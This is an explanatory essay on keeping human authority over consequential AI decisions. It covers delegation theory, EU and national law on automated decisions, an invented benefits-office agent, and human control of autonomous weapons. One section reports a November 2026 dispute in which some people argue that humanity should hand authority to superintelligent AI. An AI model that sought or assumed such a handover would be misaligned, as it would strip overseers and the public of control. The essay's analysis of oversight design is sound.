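# Keeping Human Authority over Consequential AI Decisions: Delegation, Control, Refusal and Responsibility

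## Delegation, authority and human control explained

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions as well as produce text. With access to an email account, a database or a payment system, it can send an email, change a record or spend money. Companies and public bodies have begun to give agents work that clerks, officials and professionals used to do, including some decisions about what happens to other people.

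Suppose an AI agent at a benefits office compares a woman's wage records with the benefits she received, concludes that she was overpaid by €1,200, and sends her a letter demanding the money. An official approved the letter before it went out, but he approved about forty letters that day and did not open her file. His director had signed the policy under which the agent works, and a contractor had written the agent's instructions on what counts as an overpayment. Who decided that the woman owes €1,200? The official had the right to refuse, but the agent did the reasoning, and the director and the contractor had settled much of the outcome months earlier. The woman needs an answer to know whom to ask for a review and who must correct any mistake.

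### The basic terms

A consequential decision materially changes someone's rights, money, health, work, liberty or safety, or is hard to undo. Examples include the demand for €1,200, the refusal of a loan and the dismissal of an employee. Whether a decision is consequential depends on its effect on the person, not on how sophisticated the software is. Even a simple program that sorts the post makes a consequential decision if it misfiles an appeal and the deadline passes.

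Delegation means giving another party permission to decide or act on one's behalf, while keeping the power to limit or withdraw that permission. Much of what people learned about delegation before computers still applies. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, lists what the delegating party has to do: specify the result, give only the authority needed, monitor progress, verify the output and remain accountable. He finds that the same duties apply when delegating to an AI agent, though an agent may make thousands of changes before a person would finish one. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, uses the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to sort the problems that AI agents raise: an agent may know more than the person it acts for, it has discretion over how to do the job, and it may not be loyal. Kolt argues that the conventional remedies for these problems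 have limits when the agent is a machine.

A mandate is a written delegation that records who grants permission, to which system, for what, within which limits and until when. Without one, an office may find that an AI agent has spent a year deciding how much people owe and that nobody can name the person who allowed it.

Capability is what a system is able to do, and authority is what someone has permitted it to do. Capability can easily exceed authority, so an agent's ability to perform a task is not evidence that anyone authorised it to do so. An agent that needs to write to a payments database to record debts may, with the same password, be able to stop a claimant's benefit, although no one agreed to that. Nguyen (2026), in an opinion piece for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, describes the step from a model that produces content to an agent that exercises delegated power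 as a change of "constitutional category", and warns that a permission meant for a simulated environment can become a path into the real one.

### An invented benefits office

The office in the opening example is invented, and so are all its figures, which later arguments use for calculations in hours and euros. Every year its computers flag 100,000 suspected overpayments. An AI agent examines each one and proposes a debt. The agent can write to claimants, set debts, and refer cases for prosecution. Ten reviewers, whose job is to check, approve, change or stop what the agent decides, each have 1,500 hours a year for the work.

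| | Per year | Per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected overpayments | 100,000 | 400 |
| Total of the proposed debts, at an average of €1,200 | €120 million | €480,000 |
| Wrong debts, at an error rate of 4% | 4,000 | 16 |
| Reviewing time, all ten reviewers together | 15,000 hours | 60 hours |

If the reviewers look at every case, they have nine minutes for each. The agent's three powers also differ greatly in how seriously they affect the claimant. A letter that asks for a missing payslip causes her some trouble. A debt takes money from her, and a referral for prosecution may end in a criminal record. An error rate of 4% may be tolerable for the payslip letters but is very hard to defend for the referrals.

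### Formal and real authority

The official who approved forty letters had the right to decide but very little influence on what he decided. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and examines when someone has one without the other.

Suppose a manager must approve every new warehouse. An analyst spends three weeks comparing sites and recommends one. The manager has an hour to read his summary and decide. She can refuse, so she keeps formal authority. But she knows almost nothing about the sites the analyst left out, and if she chose another site herself, she would probably choose a worse one. So she signs, and the analyst has in effect chosen the site.

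Aghion and Tirole express this in a small model. Let *E* be the probability that the manager learns for herself how good each option is, and *e* the probability that the analyst does. Her best option is worth *B* to her. The analyst's favourite is worth on average only a part of that, α*B*, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Informing herself costs her effort, *g*(*E*). When she keeps the right to decide, she can expect

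*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers the cases in which she knows the options and takes the best. The second covers those in which she does not know them, the analyst does, and she accepts his proposal. The second term can account for most of her gain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she can properly examine one proposal in ten (*E* = 0.1), the analyst nearly always knows the options (*e* = 0.9), and their interests agree fairly well (α = 0.8). She then makes 10% of the decisions on her own judgment and accepts the analyst's preferred option in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither of them knows enough and nothing happens. Her average gain, before counting her effort, is about 0.75*B*, compared with 0.1*B* if she rejected everything she had not examined herself.

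Signing is therefore sensible. The model does not assume that she is lazy, and a more conscientious manager with the same hour would sign too. Looking into more proposals would give her more control, but each further step towards full knowledge takes more effort than the one before. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate even when the superior keeps every formal right, including an overloaded superior, urgent deadlines, and several superiors sharing the supervision. They also note that much depends on timing. External members of a thesis jury, for example, usually have to accept a thesis they first see when it is finished. A reviewer who first sees a case after the demand for payment has been drafted is in much the same position.

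(Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" for handing over the formal right itself, so that the superior can no longer overrule. In the sense used here the person who delegates can always take the permission back.)

The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction to AI agents in a November 2026 essay, "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". Its central claim, as reported in Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026), is that an agent can do much to shape a decision that somebody else formally makes. Foss started from a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which professional analysts mostly chose whichever option their AI agent had been told to favour on the basis of a coin flip. He warned against reading the result as the rate at which experts defer in general. He was interested in how the influence works, and argued that whoever gathers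 the evidence and frames the choice has done most of the deciding before the person who signs off gets involved.

Foss concludes from this that a reviewer needs three things. The first is enough expertise to know what would make a recommendation doubtful. The second is independent judgment, which means weighing alternatives before adopting the agent's framing of the question. The third is effective authority, which means having time, access to information, and freedom from pressure that makes approval automatic. Heil adds a case from his own work that shows how independence can fail even when people are trying to be careful. At a workshop on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, users checked that the sources behind an answer existed but not whether anyone had updated them in 2026, and nobody had. Foss also points out that several signatures may provide little more assurance than one. If three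 departments use the same AI system and all recommend the same investment, their agreement may come from shared premises.

The parallel between AI agents and human subordinates is imperfect. Foss grants that AI agents do not have incentives in the usual sense. Aghion and Tirole's analyst may favour a poor warehouse because it helps his career or spares him work, and a program has no career. But its training or instructions can still bias its proposals, and the manager's difficulty comes from not knowing the options, whatever the cause of the bias. This part of the theory therefore carries over well. Aghion and Tirole's argument that losing control can be beneficial fits less easily. They found that a subordinate whose boss rarely overrules him has more reason to look for good projects, but an office does not have to motivate its software this way. Letting the agent decide mainly saves time,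 which is a weaker justification for signing something without knowing what it is.

A more serious gap for public decisions is that the model includes only two parties, and the manager bears the cost of a bad warehouse herself. In the benefits office, a reviewer who signs without reading will be right 96 times in 100, which looks like a good record to him. The other four decisions harm claimants, whom the model leaves out.

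Official bodies now share some of this doubt. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, cites a September 2026 report in which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame much of the problem on design. They consider the tools users need to check an agent's work virtually absent, even though guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check it.

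### Three positions for the human

People often use "human in the loop" loosely to describe any arrangement that involves a person, but that person can occupy three quite different positions.

In the strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person approves each action before it happens. In the benefits office, a reviewer must approve every letter before it is sent and can override the agent, that is, reject, change or reverse what it proposed. Every case gets a human decision, at least formally. This approach causes delay and requires staff, and the quality of the check depends on what a reviewer can do in nine minutes.

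A person may instead watch while the system acts, with the power to stop it, which is usually called human on the loop. The agent sends its 400 letters a day while a reviewer follows the figures and halts it if, for example, the number of debts suddenly doubles. One person can watch a great deal this way, but a single wrong debt among 400 will not show up in the figures. Halting the agent also does not recall the letters already sent, and a system as fast as the ones Spinellis describes may send very many before anyone reacts.

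A person may also set the purposes and limits and leave individual cases to the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term human-in-command for the arrangement in which people determine the AI's high-level functioning. Without reading individual letters, the director of the office might rule that the agent may set debts up to €500, must pass anything larger to a reviewer, and may never refer a case for prosecution.

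Many arrangements mix the three. Walmart's system for purchases by AI agents lets customers either require approval for each purchase or set a spending limit, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in *Reading List* (Hutchison, 2026). A limit is probably enough for a week's groceries. An office could likewise let its agent send payslip letters freely but hold every referral for approval.

Approval of each action may not be the safest position. A position settles who has formal authority to intervene and when, but it does not show who has real authority over the outcome. A reviewer who passes all 400 letters stops nothing, whereas a €500 limit that the payment system enforces holds in every case, including those that nobody looks at. But a limit cannot detect that a woman's wage record belongs to someone else with the same name. That requires a person or another system to examine the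 case.

### Five questions about any delegation

Anyone setting up or evaluating a delegation to an AI system can work through five steps. They come in this order because even excellent reviewers cannot make up for a delegation that the office had no right to make, and naming someone to blame is a poor substitute for a working control.

1. **Was the decision open to delegation?** Some decisions may have to be reserved decisions, which only a person may make, whatever the system's accuracy. Referral for prosecution is the obvious candidate in the benefits office.
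2. **Was it properly delegated and bounded?** Someone entitled to grant the permission must have granted it, in a mandate whose limits hold even where the agent is capable of more.
3. **Can a competent person control it?** This takes time, knowledge and the power to override. It also takes some proof that reviewers use them, since people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong.
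4. **Can people refuse?** Refusal here means a person's decision not to approve, carry out or be subject to an AI decision. The reviewer who will not sign, the bailiff who will not collect and the claimant who wants a human being to look at her file are all refusing, and each needs a different protection.
5. **Who answers?** Every delegation needs an accountable owner, the named person who approved it and answers for it within the organisation. Otherwise the woman with the €1,200 letter may fall into a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems to have had the control or knowledge needed to be fairly blamed.

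## Choosing which decisions a person must make

Anyone who hands work to an AI system has to sort the decisions involved into three classes. Reserved decisions stay with a person. If a decision is delegable with approval, the AI prepares it and a reviewer must agree before it takes effect. If it is delegable, the AI acts by itself within set limits. Each decision is classified separately because one system may make several kinds. The benefits office's payslip letters, debts and referrals, for instance, may belong in different classes.

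Legislators and courts have already done some of the sorting, so the law comes first. (Weapons have rules of their own.)

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The most general rule in Europe is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome.

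The exceptions cover less of a public office's work than they appear to. A claimant has no contract with the benefits office, and her consent means little if she needs the money for rent, so the office needs a statute that lets it set debts by machine. Without one, a person has to decide on each of its 100,000 debts a year, including those for €20, because a debt to the state is a legal effect whatever its size.

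In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, it outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

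The judges wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which does not know how the score was produced. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ruling attaches the legal duties to real authority, regardless of who has the formal right to decide. The Court did not define "strongly", and a lender that follows the score in 60% of cases could still argue that it does not rely on the score strongly enough for the ruling to apply.

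Having a person sign off on an automated decision does not help much. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must review it and consider all the relevant data.

### The pending amendment

The EU is amending Article 22. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws, would reword the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Liberties, another campaign group, linked the package to automated welfare decisions and recalled the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly pursued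 thousands of families for fraud.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council, have accepted part of the criticism. In April 2026 the Council's presidency proposed a compromise, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but would loosen the contract exception. Data protection authorities have read "necessary" narrowly, so a bank that could have a clerk assess a loan application cannot easily claim that it needs a machine to do so. Under a recital in the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company would not be barred from automating a decision merely because a human could also take it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

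None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its own in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the two cannot start before then (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. Until the institutions agree, the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling apply. The dispute over contracts matters a good deal to banks, insurers and platforms, but hardly at all to a benefits office, because it needs a statute either way.

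### Laws that name the decision

Article 22 covers every significant decision but allows exceptions, whereas other laws cover a particular decision and allow none. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who drive, deliver or clean through an app. Under its Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other equally detrimental decision, "shall be taken by a human being". Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. The rule applies even if the worker consents to automation or the software improves, so this is a fully reserved decision.

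California has a similar rule for health insurance. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law does not stop insurers from letting software approve treatment immediately. Other institutions can copy this. A benefits office could let its agent drop a suspected overpayment on its own, but require a person to decide on any demand for repayment. Wrong decisions in claimants' favour would then get less attention, but all taxpayers would share their cost, whereas a wrong demand falls on one person.

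German administrative law does not allow full automation of decisions that require judgment. Under §35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, as when it "may" withdraw a licence. It has a margin of assessment when it must judge whether a loose term such as "suitable" fits the case. Calculating a fee from a fixed table involves neither.

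German benefits offices work under a looser provision, §31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which allows full automation as long as nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss, such as that the wage record belongs to someone else with the same name.

In France, a public body may leave an individual decision to an algorithm only if it can explain that decision. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a law that allows such decisions under several conditions. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. It may not use the algorithm to process sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. If the person appeals, the authority must reconsider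 the decision without relying on the algorithm alone. It must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it was applied to their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

An office that runs an agent on a large language model would struggle to meet the last condition. Even if the model doesn't change between cases, few offices could explain in detail how it weighed a given payslip. Better methods for explaining models could allow more decisions to be automated in France, but the German Act would still prohibit automation wherever the official has discretion.

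The EU has so far reserved judicial decisions for people only as a principle. Recital 61 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, because final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding by itself. The binding articles classify AI for use by courts as high-risk, a broad class in which the European Commission's *AI Act* also lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and some systems that control access to essential public services. High-risk status brings duties, including human oversight under Article 14, but does not reserve the decision for a person.

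The same law bans some uses outright. One ban relevant to fraud investigators covers systems that predict whether an individual will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. It does not cover systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts. An agent may therefore point out that a claimant's wage records contradict her form, but the office would risk violating the ban if the agent rated claimants by how likely people of their age and district are to cheat.

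### Criteria for the decisions that remain

The law usually does not settle whether a person must make a given decision. Where it doesn't, an institution can consider whether the decision is reversible, how much harm a wrong decision would do, whether the decision calls for discretion or mercy, and whether its legitimacy depends on a person holding the office.

How irreversible a decision is depends on what a correction would leave unrepaired and how long the correction would take. The office has the power to cancel a debt of €1,200 at any time. But if that takes eight months, and the woman has meanwhile borrowed at high interest or lost her flat, the cancellation does not put her back where she was. In November 2026 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.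 It favours letting lower-risk applications move faster, but calls for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. It does not call for a person to make every irreversible decision.

That restraint seems right. A tired official can make an irreversible mistake just as a machine can, so when a decision can't be undone, that is a reason to use whatever method is most likely to get it right.

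The severity of a harm depends on who suffers it and how many people it affects. A €300 deduction is a nuisance to one claimant but a month's food to another, so the institution should sort decisions by the worst harm it can reasonably expect rather than the average. An official who misreads a rule gets only his own cases wrong, while an agent may get all 100,000 wrong in the same way before anybody notices.

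Severity, like irreversibility, is a matter of degree, and the case for human involvement based on it weakens as the system improves. If the system makes half as many serious mistakes as officials do, returning the decision to the officials doubles the number of people harmed. Both criteria are good reasons to require approval, testing and delay, but they don't clearly justify reserving a decision for people however accurate the system is.

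*Discretion and mercy.* Some decisions have no right answer in advance against which to measure accuracy. For example, a law may let an office waive a debt when repayment would be unreasonable. If a woman overclaimed while nursing her dying mother, someone has to weigh the reasons for and against making her repay, and take responsibility for the judgment. A model trained on officials' past decisions may predict quite well what they would do next. But legislators grant this power largely for cases that nobody foresaw, and the model will also reproduce past officials' habits, such as being more lenient with people who write good letters.

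The objection to this is that officials show mercy inconsistently. Two claimants in the same situation can get different answers from two officials, or from the same official at different times of day. A legislature that dislikes this can replace the discretion with a fixed rule, which a machine can then apply. An office should not make that choice for the legislature by buying software.

*Office.* Some decisions count only because particular people made them. Even if a program could predict jury verdicts with 99% accuracy, its output would not be a verdict, just as an accurate opinion poll is not an election. To explain why, the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge should be exposed to the same kind of judgment themselves, and a machine never can be. A practical test is whether the affected person would have a legitimate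 complaint even if the outcome were correct. A convicted man would have one if software had written the verdict, but a pensioner would not if software had calculated her pension correctly. Most administrative decisions are more like the pension calculation.

### The right to a human decision

Some people would go further and give everyone the right to have a person make any important decision about them. They argue that only a person can listen to an explanation and answer it, and that a statistical system treats the claimant as a member of a group, although she is entitled to have her own case examined. Some add that it is degrading to have one's life changed by something that cannot understand what a life is.

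The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined such arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2020, and found no general justification for the right. He considered accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment, and harms that spill over onto others. Each of these requires comparing machine decisions with the human decisions people actually get. Officials make mistakes too. In mass programmes they often decide without hearing anyone and give reasons from a template. They also generalise from groups, usually without recording it. Huq proposed instead a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 80% of the claimants it rates as 80% likely to owe money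 do owe it. Huq's proposed right would also be the means of addressing due process, privacy and discrimination.

Suppose experienced officials in the invented office would get 7% of debts wrong without the agent, which gets 4% wrong. With a right to a human decision on every debt, 3,000 more people a year would then receive wrong demands, and it would be strange to justify this to them as protecting their dignity.

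Huq's argument is strong against a general right to a human decision but weaker against a short list of decisions reserved for people. Checking calibration requires a fact to compare with the prediction, such as whether the woman earned the wages. There is no such fact for a hardship waiver. Even for plain facts, the check may be less reliable than it looks, because offices usually measure errors against their own files. If an office has investigated mainly single mothers for years, its records will contain many overpayments to single mothers, and a model can be perfectly calibrated to those records. Calibration is also measured across many cases, so it doesn't help the woman whose record is really someone else's unless somebody can look into her complaint.

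He also wrote before AI agents could hold a conversation. A current system can let a claimant finish and respond to each of her points, probably more patiently than an official who has nine minutes. This somewhat weakens the argument about listening and strengthens his side, although the reasons a model gives may not be what produced the result.

A middle option between the two rights is for the machine to decide first and a person to decide again for those who ask. Article 22 requires this under its contract and consent exceptions, and the French Council requires it on appeal. It costs far less than a human decision for everybody, but people who are ill, frightened or poor at reading official letters rarely ask.

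### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies had a similar argument about superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass human intelligence. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, believe humanity will and in many cases should hand authority to such systems. According to Mills, they reason by analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they argue, people should drive much less, if at all. Similarly, if AI proved better than every human at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping people in charge of those things would be irrational and perhaps unethical.

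Mills attributed similar views to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. She cited a February interview in which he said people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" once society has had time to adapt. She also reported that he expected people to want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Rivals had already objected, though without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency, control and voice in the future is "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

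Amodei answered on 25 November that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he complained that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting an AI system complete a particular task from beginning to end. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that some automation might have to slow down or stop, for instance where it threatens severe job losses or where AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his earlier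 remarks or said where to draw the line on AI building its successors.

The car argument holds for cars because everyone agrees that a crash is bad, anyone can count crashes, and nobody's authority depends on having driven the car in person. If those conditions hold elsewhere, as they may in reading certain scans, then insisting on a slower and less accurate human hurts people, and those who insist should admit it. The conditions fail where people disagree about what a good outcome is. An AI could distribute public money better than a parliament only by someone's standard, and choosing that standard is most of a parliament's job. The "terrible sales pitch" is a weaker answer than it sounds, because hardly anyone would have to give up all control of the future to have a machine design a drug.

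Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is clear at the extremes. Designing a cancer drug is a task, and deciding which patients the state will pay to treat is governing. Most delegated public work falls in between and is harder to classify. The benefits office's agent completes a task when it subtracts one figure from another, but the office governs in a small way when it then uses the force of the state to demand €1,200. An institution can often split such a decision by having the machine do the calculation and a person make the demand. It also has to consider the combined effect of many tasks. If the agent must work out for itself whether a tip or a birthday gift counts as income, and does so 100,000 times a year, its answers become the country's benefits policy although nobody adopted one. A person with the power to make that policy should decide what counts as income, and the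 agent should apply that decision.

The executives may disagree less than their language suggests. Castro notes that Altman's position is close to Amodei's, and Amodei complained that some competitors repeat phrases about human control while building much the same products. None of them listed the decisions that a person must make.

### Sorting the benefits office's decisions

For the invented office, the law and the criteria give the following result.

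| Action | Law | Harm and reversal | Discretion or office | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for a missing payslip | No legal effect of its own | Slight; a second letter puts it right | None | Delegable |
| Demand for repayment | Legal effect, so full automation needs a statute | Money can be refunded, its consequences often cannot | Little in the calculation, a good deal in waiving the debt | Delegable with approval |
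| Referral for prosecution | Criminal procedure and data protection rules for criminal matters may apply | Investigation, trial, perhaps a criminal record | Whether the case deserves prosecution at all | Reserved |

The payslip letter belongs in the lowest class only if nothing happens automatically when the claimant fails to answer. Offices often add a sentence saying that payments stop after fourteen days without a reply. An agent that sends such a letter has in effect decided to stop the benefit of anyone who misses it because they are in hospital or have moved house. The office can still delegate the letter if it refers every case without a reply to a person.

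Demands for repayment are the hardest decisions to assign, because the law favours leaving them to an official but the workload leaves little time for each one. Suppose that 1,000 cases a year are serious enough to consider for prosecution, and that an official needs three hours for each. That takes 3,000 of the reviewers' 15,000 hours and leaves them about seven minutes for each of the 100,000 debts, down from nine. If a statute allowed the agent to set debts of up to €500 by itself, and 60,000 of the debts were that small, the reviewers would have eighteen minutes for each of the other 40,000. At the same 4% error rate, 2,400 people a year would then receive a wrong demand that no official had reviewed. If the average small debt were €250, those demands would total €600,000 a year. Whether longer reviews of the large debts justify those errors is a political question, which is a reason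 for a legislature to enact the statute. Hardship waivers should stay with an official in any case, because they are purely discretionary.

Referral for prosecution is reserved for an official mainly because of the judgment it requires. She must decide whether the claimant meant to deceive and, if so, whether prosecution is right given the claimant's age and illness and the size of the sum. Severity is a further reason, because a refund and an apology do not repair a wrong prosecution. Severity alone would no longer justify reserving the decision if the agent became accurate enough, but the need for this judgment still would.

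### How a reserved decision leaks

An office can choose the right decisions to reserve for people and still, in effect, let the AI make them. Suppose an AI agent gives each of 100,000 files a fraud score from 0 to 100 and sends the 1,000 that score above 90 to an official, with the score printed on the first page. The office allows her ten minutes per file instead of three hours. She refers 980 people for prosecution and declines to refer the other 20.

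The records contain 1,000 human decisions, and her refusals changed 20 outcomes. In the other 99,980 cases the score determined the result, because she either followed it or never saw the file. High agreement does not prove that she failed to think, since the agent may have picked its cases well. But the score was the reason she received a file, and with ten minutes and that score in front of her, she can hardly have formed a view of whether the claimant meant to deceive.

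This is close to the situation in the SCHUFA case, with the official in the place of the lender. That case involved two separate companies, and the Court has not ruled that a score passed within one organisation counts in the same way. But the purpose of the ruling applies here too, and together with the guidelines on fabricated human involvement, it gives a claimant's lawyer a good argument that the office has automated its referrals. If the office counts as a criminal-law authority, a separate EU directive with a similar prohibition applies.

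The official loses some control over the decision before she opens a file. Somebody set the threshold at 90. At 80, the office might have considered 3,000 people for prosecution, so that setting, which a contractor may have chosen, did more to determine who faces trial than the official did all year. The agent also chose which documents to put in the file and in what order. The approval form can also favor acceptance if it requires written reasons to decline a referral but only a single click to accept one.

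For the official to make the decision herself, the office has to change what she receives. The agent may collect the wage records, the claim form and whatever the claimant has written, but it gives no score and no recommendation on guilt. The official writes her own reasons for each referral and, with the same effort, for each refusal. Someone with authority over prosecution policy sets the rule for selecting files. Each month the official also gets a few randomly chosen files that were not selected, so that the office can find out what the rule misses. This takes the three hours per file, or 3,000 hours a year. If the office budgets only the 167 hours that the scored version takes, the official will just sign what the agent recommends.

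## Keeping people in charge of decisions to use force

Nobody can correct a wrong decision to kill once it has been carried out, as a court can with a wrong referral for prosecution, and the person killed never gets to object. If any decision should be made by a person, this one should. But armed forces also have a better reason than a benefits office to let a machine act alone, because they may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

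The laws on automated decisions do not cover military decisions to use force. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, does apply. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians (distinction). They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality), and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall on states and people, but the law does not specify when a person has to decide.

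### From detection to strike

Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers that the enemy has mounted on lorries and hidden in a valley. It has a drone that can search for and attack them. The example is invented, but most attacks of this kind go through the same five steps.

| Link | What the machine can do | What a person can decide there |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out a warm, moving object | Where and when to search |
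| Identification | Classify it as a rocket launcher | What counts as a launcher, and how certain the software must be |
| Selection | Choose it from the objects in view | Whether to attack this one, given who is near it |
| Approval | Pass the target to the weapon | Whether to accept the proposed attack |
| Strike | Release and guide the munition | Whether to stop it while that is still possible |

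Approval is a poor place for the only human in the chain of decisions, though it is where most people picture one. Like the official with the fraud scores, the officer who approves a strike did not set the software's threshold and doesn't see the lorries it passed over. Selecting the target demands more of him, because he has to look at what surrounds the lorry. The power to stop a strike helps only if he can notice a mistake before the munition arrives.

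A commander decides where and when to send a drone and what kind of target it should look for. If the drone does everything else alone, this is the only human decision in the attack. Governments disagree about whether it can be enough human control. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, raised the issue at a consultation described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He asked governments whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while the system selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgment and control before that.

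### Three formulas, word by word

Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. "Meaningful" rules out token human involvement, and "control" implies the power to change what happens. No treaty defines the phrase. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of such control. On that view, an officer who supervises a system without knowing how it picks targets lacks meaningful control.

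The United States uses a looser formula than the campaigners do. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Allow" concerns what the design lets officers do with the weapon. "Appropriate levels" lets the amount of judgment vary with the weapon and the situation. "Judgment" replaces control, and it applies to the use of force in general, not to each target. American officials have explained that the formula does not require manual control of the weapon, but broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander who chose the area, the time and the type of target could well meet that standard.

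The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Such a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask for new input. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Systems that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision are exempt from this review as long as they do not select people as targets. The definitions remain in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

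The UN group working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began with a third formula. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft therefore requires as much control as compliance takes, so anyone who reads the law as undemanding will also conclude that it requires little control.

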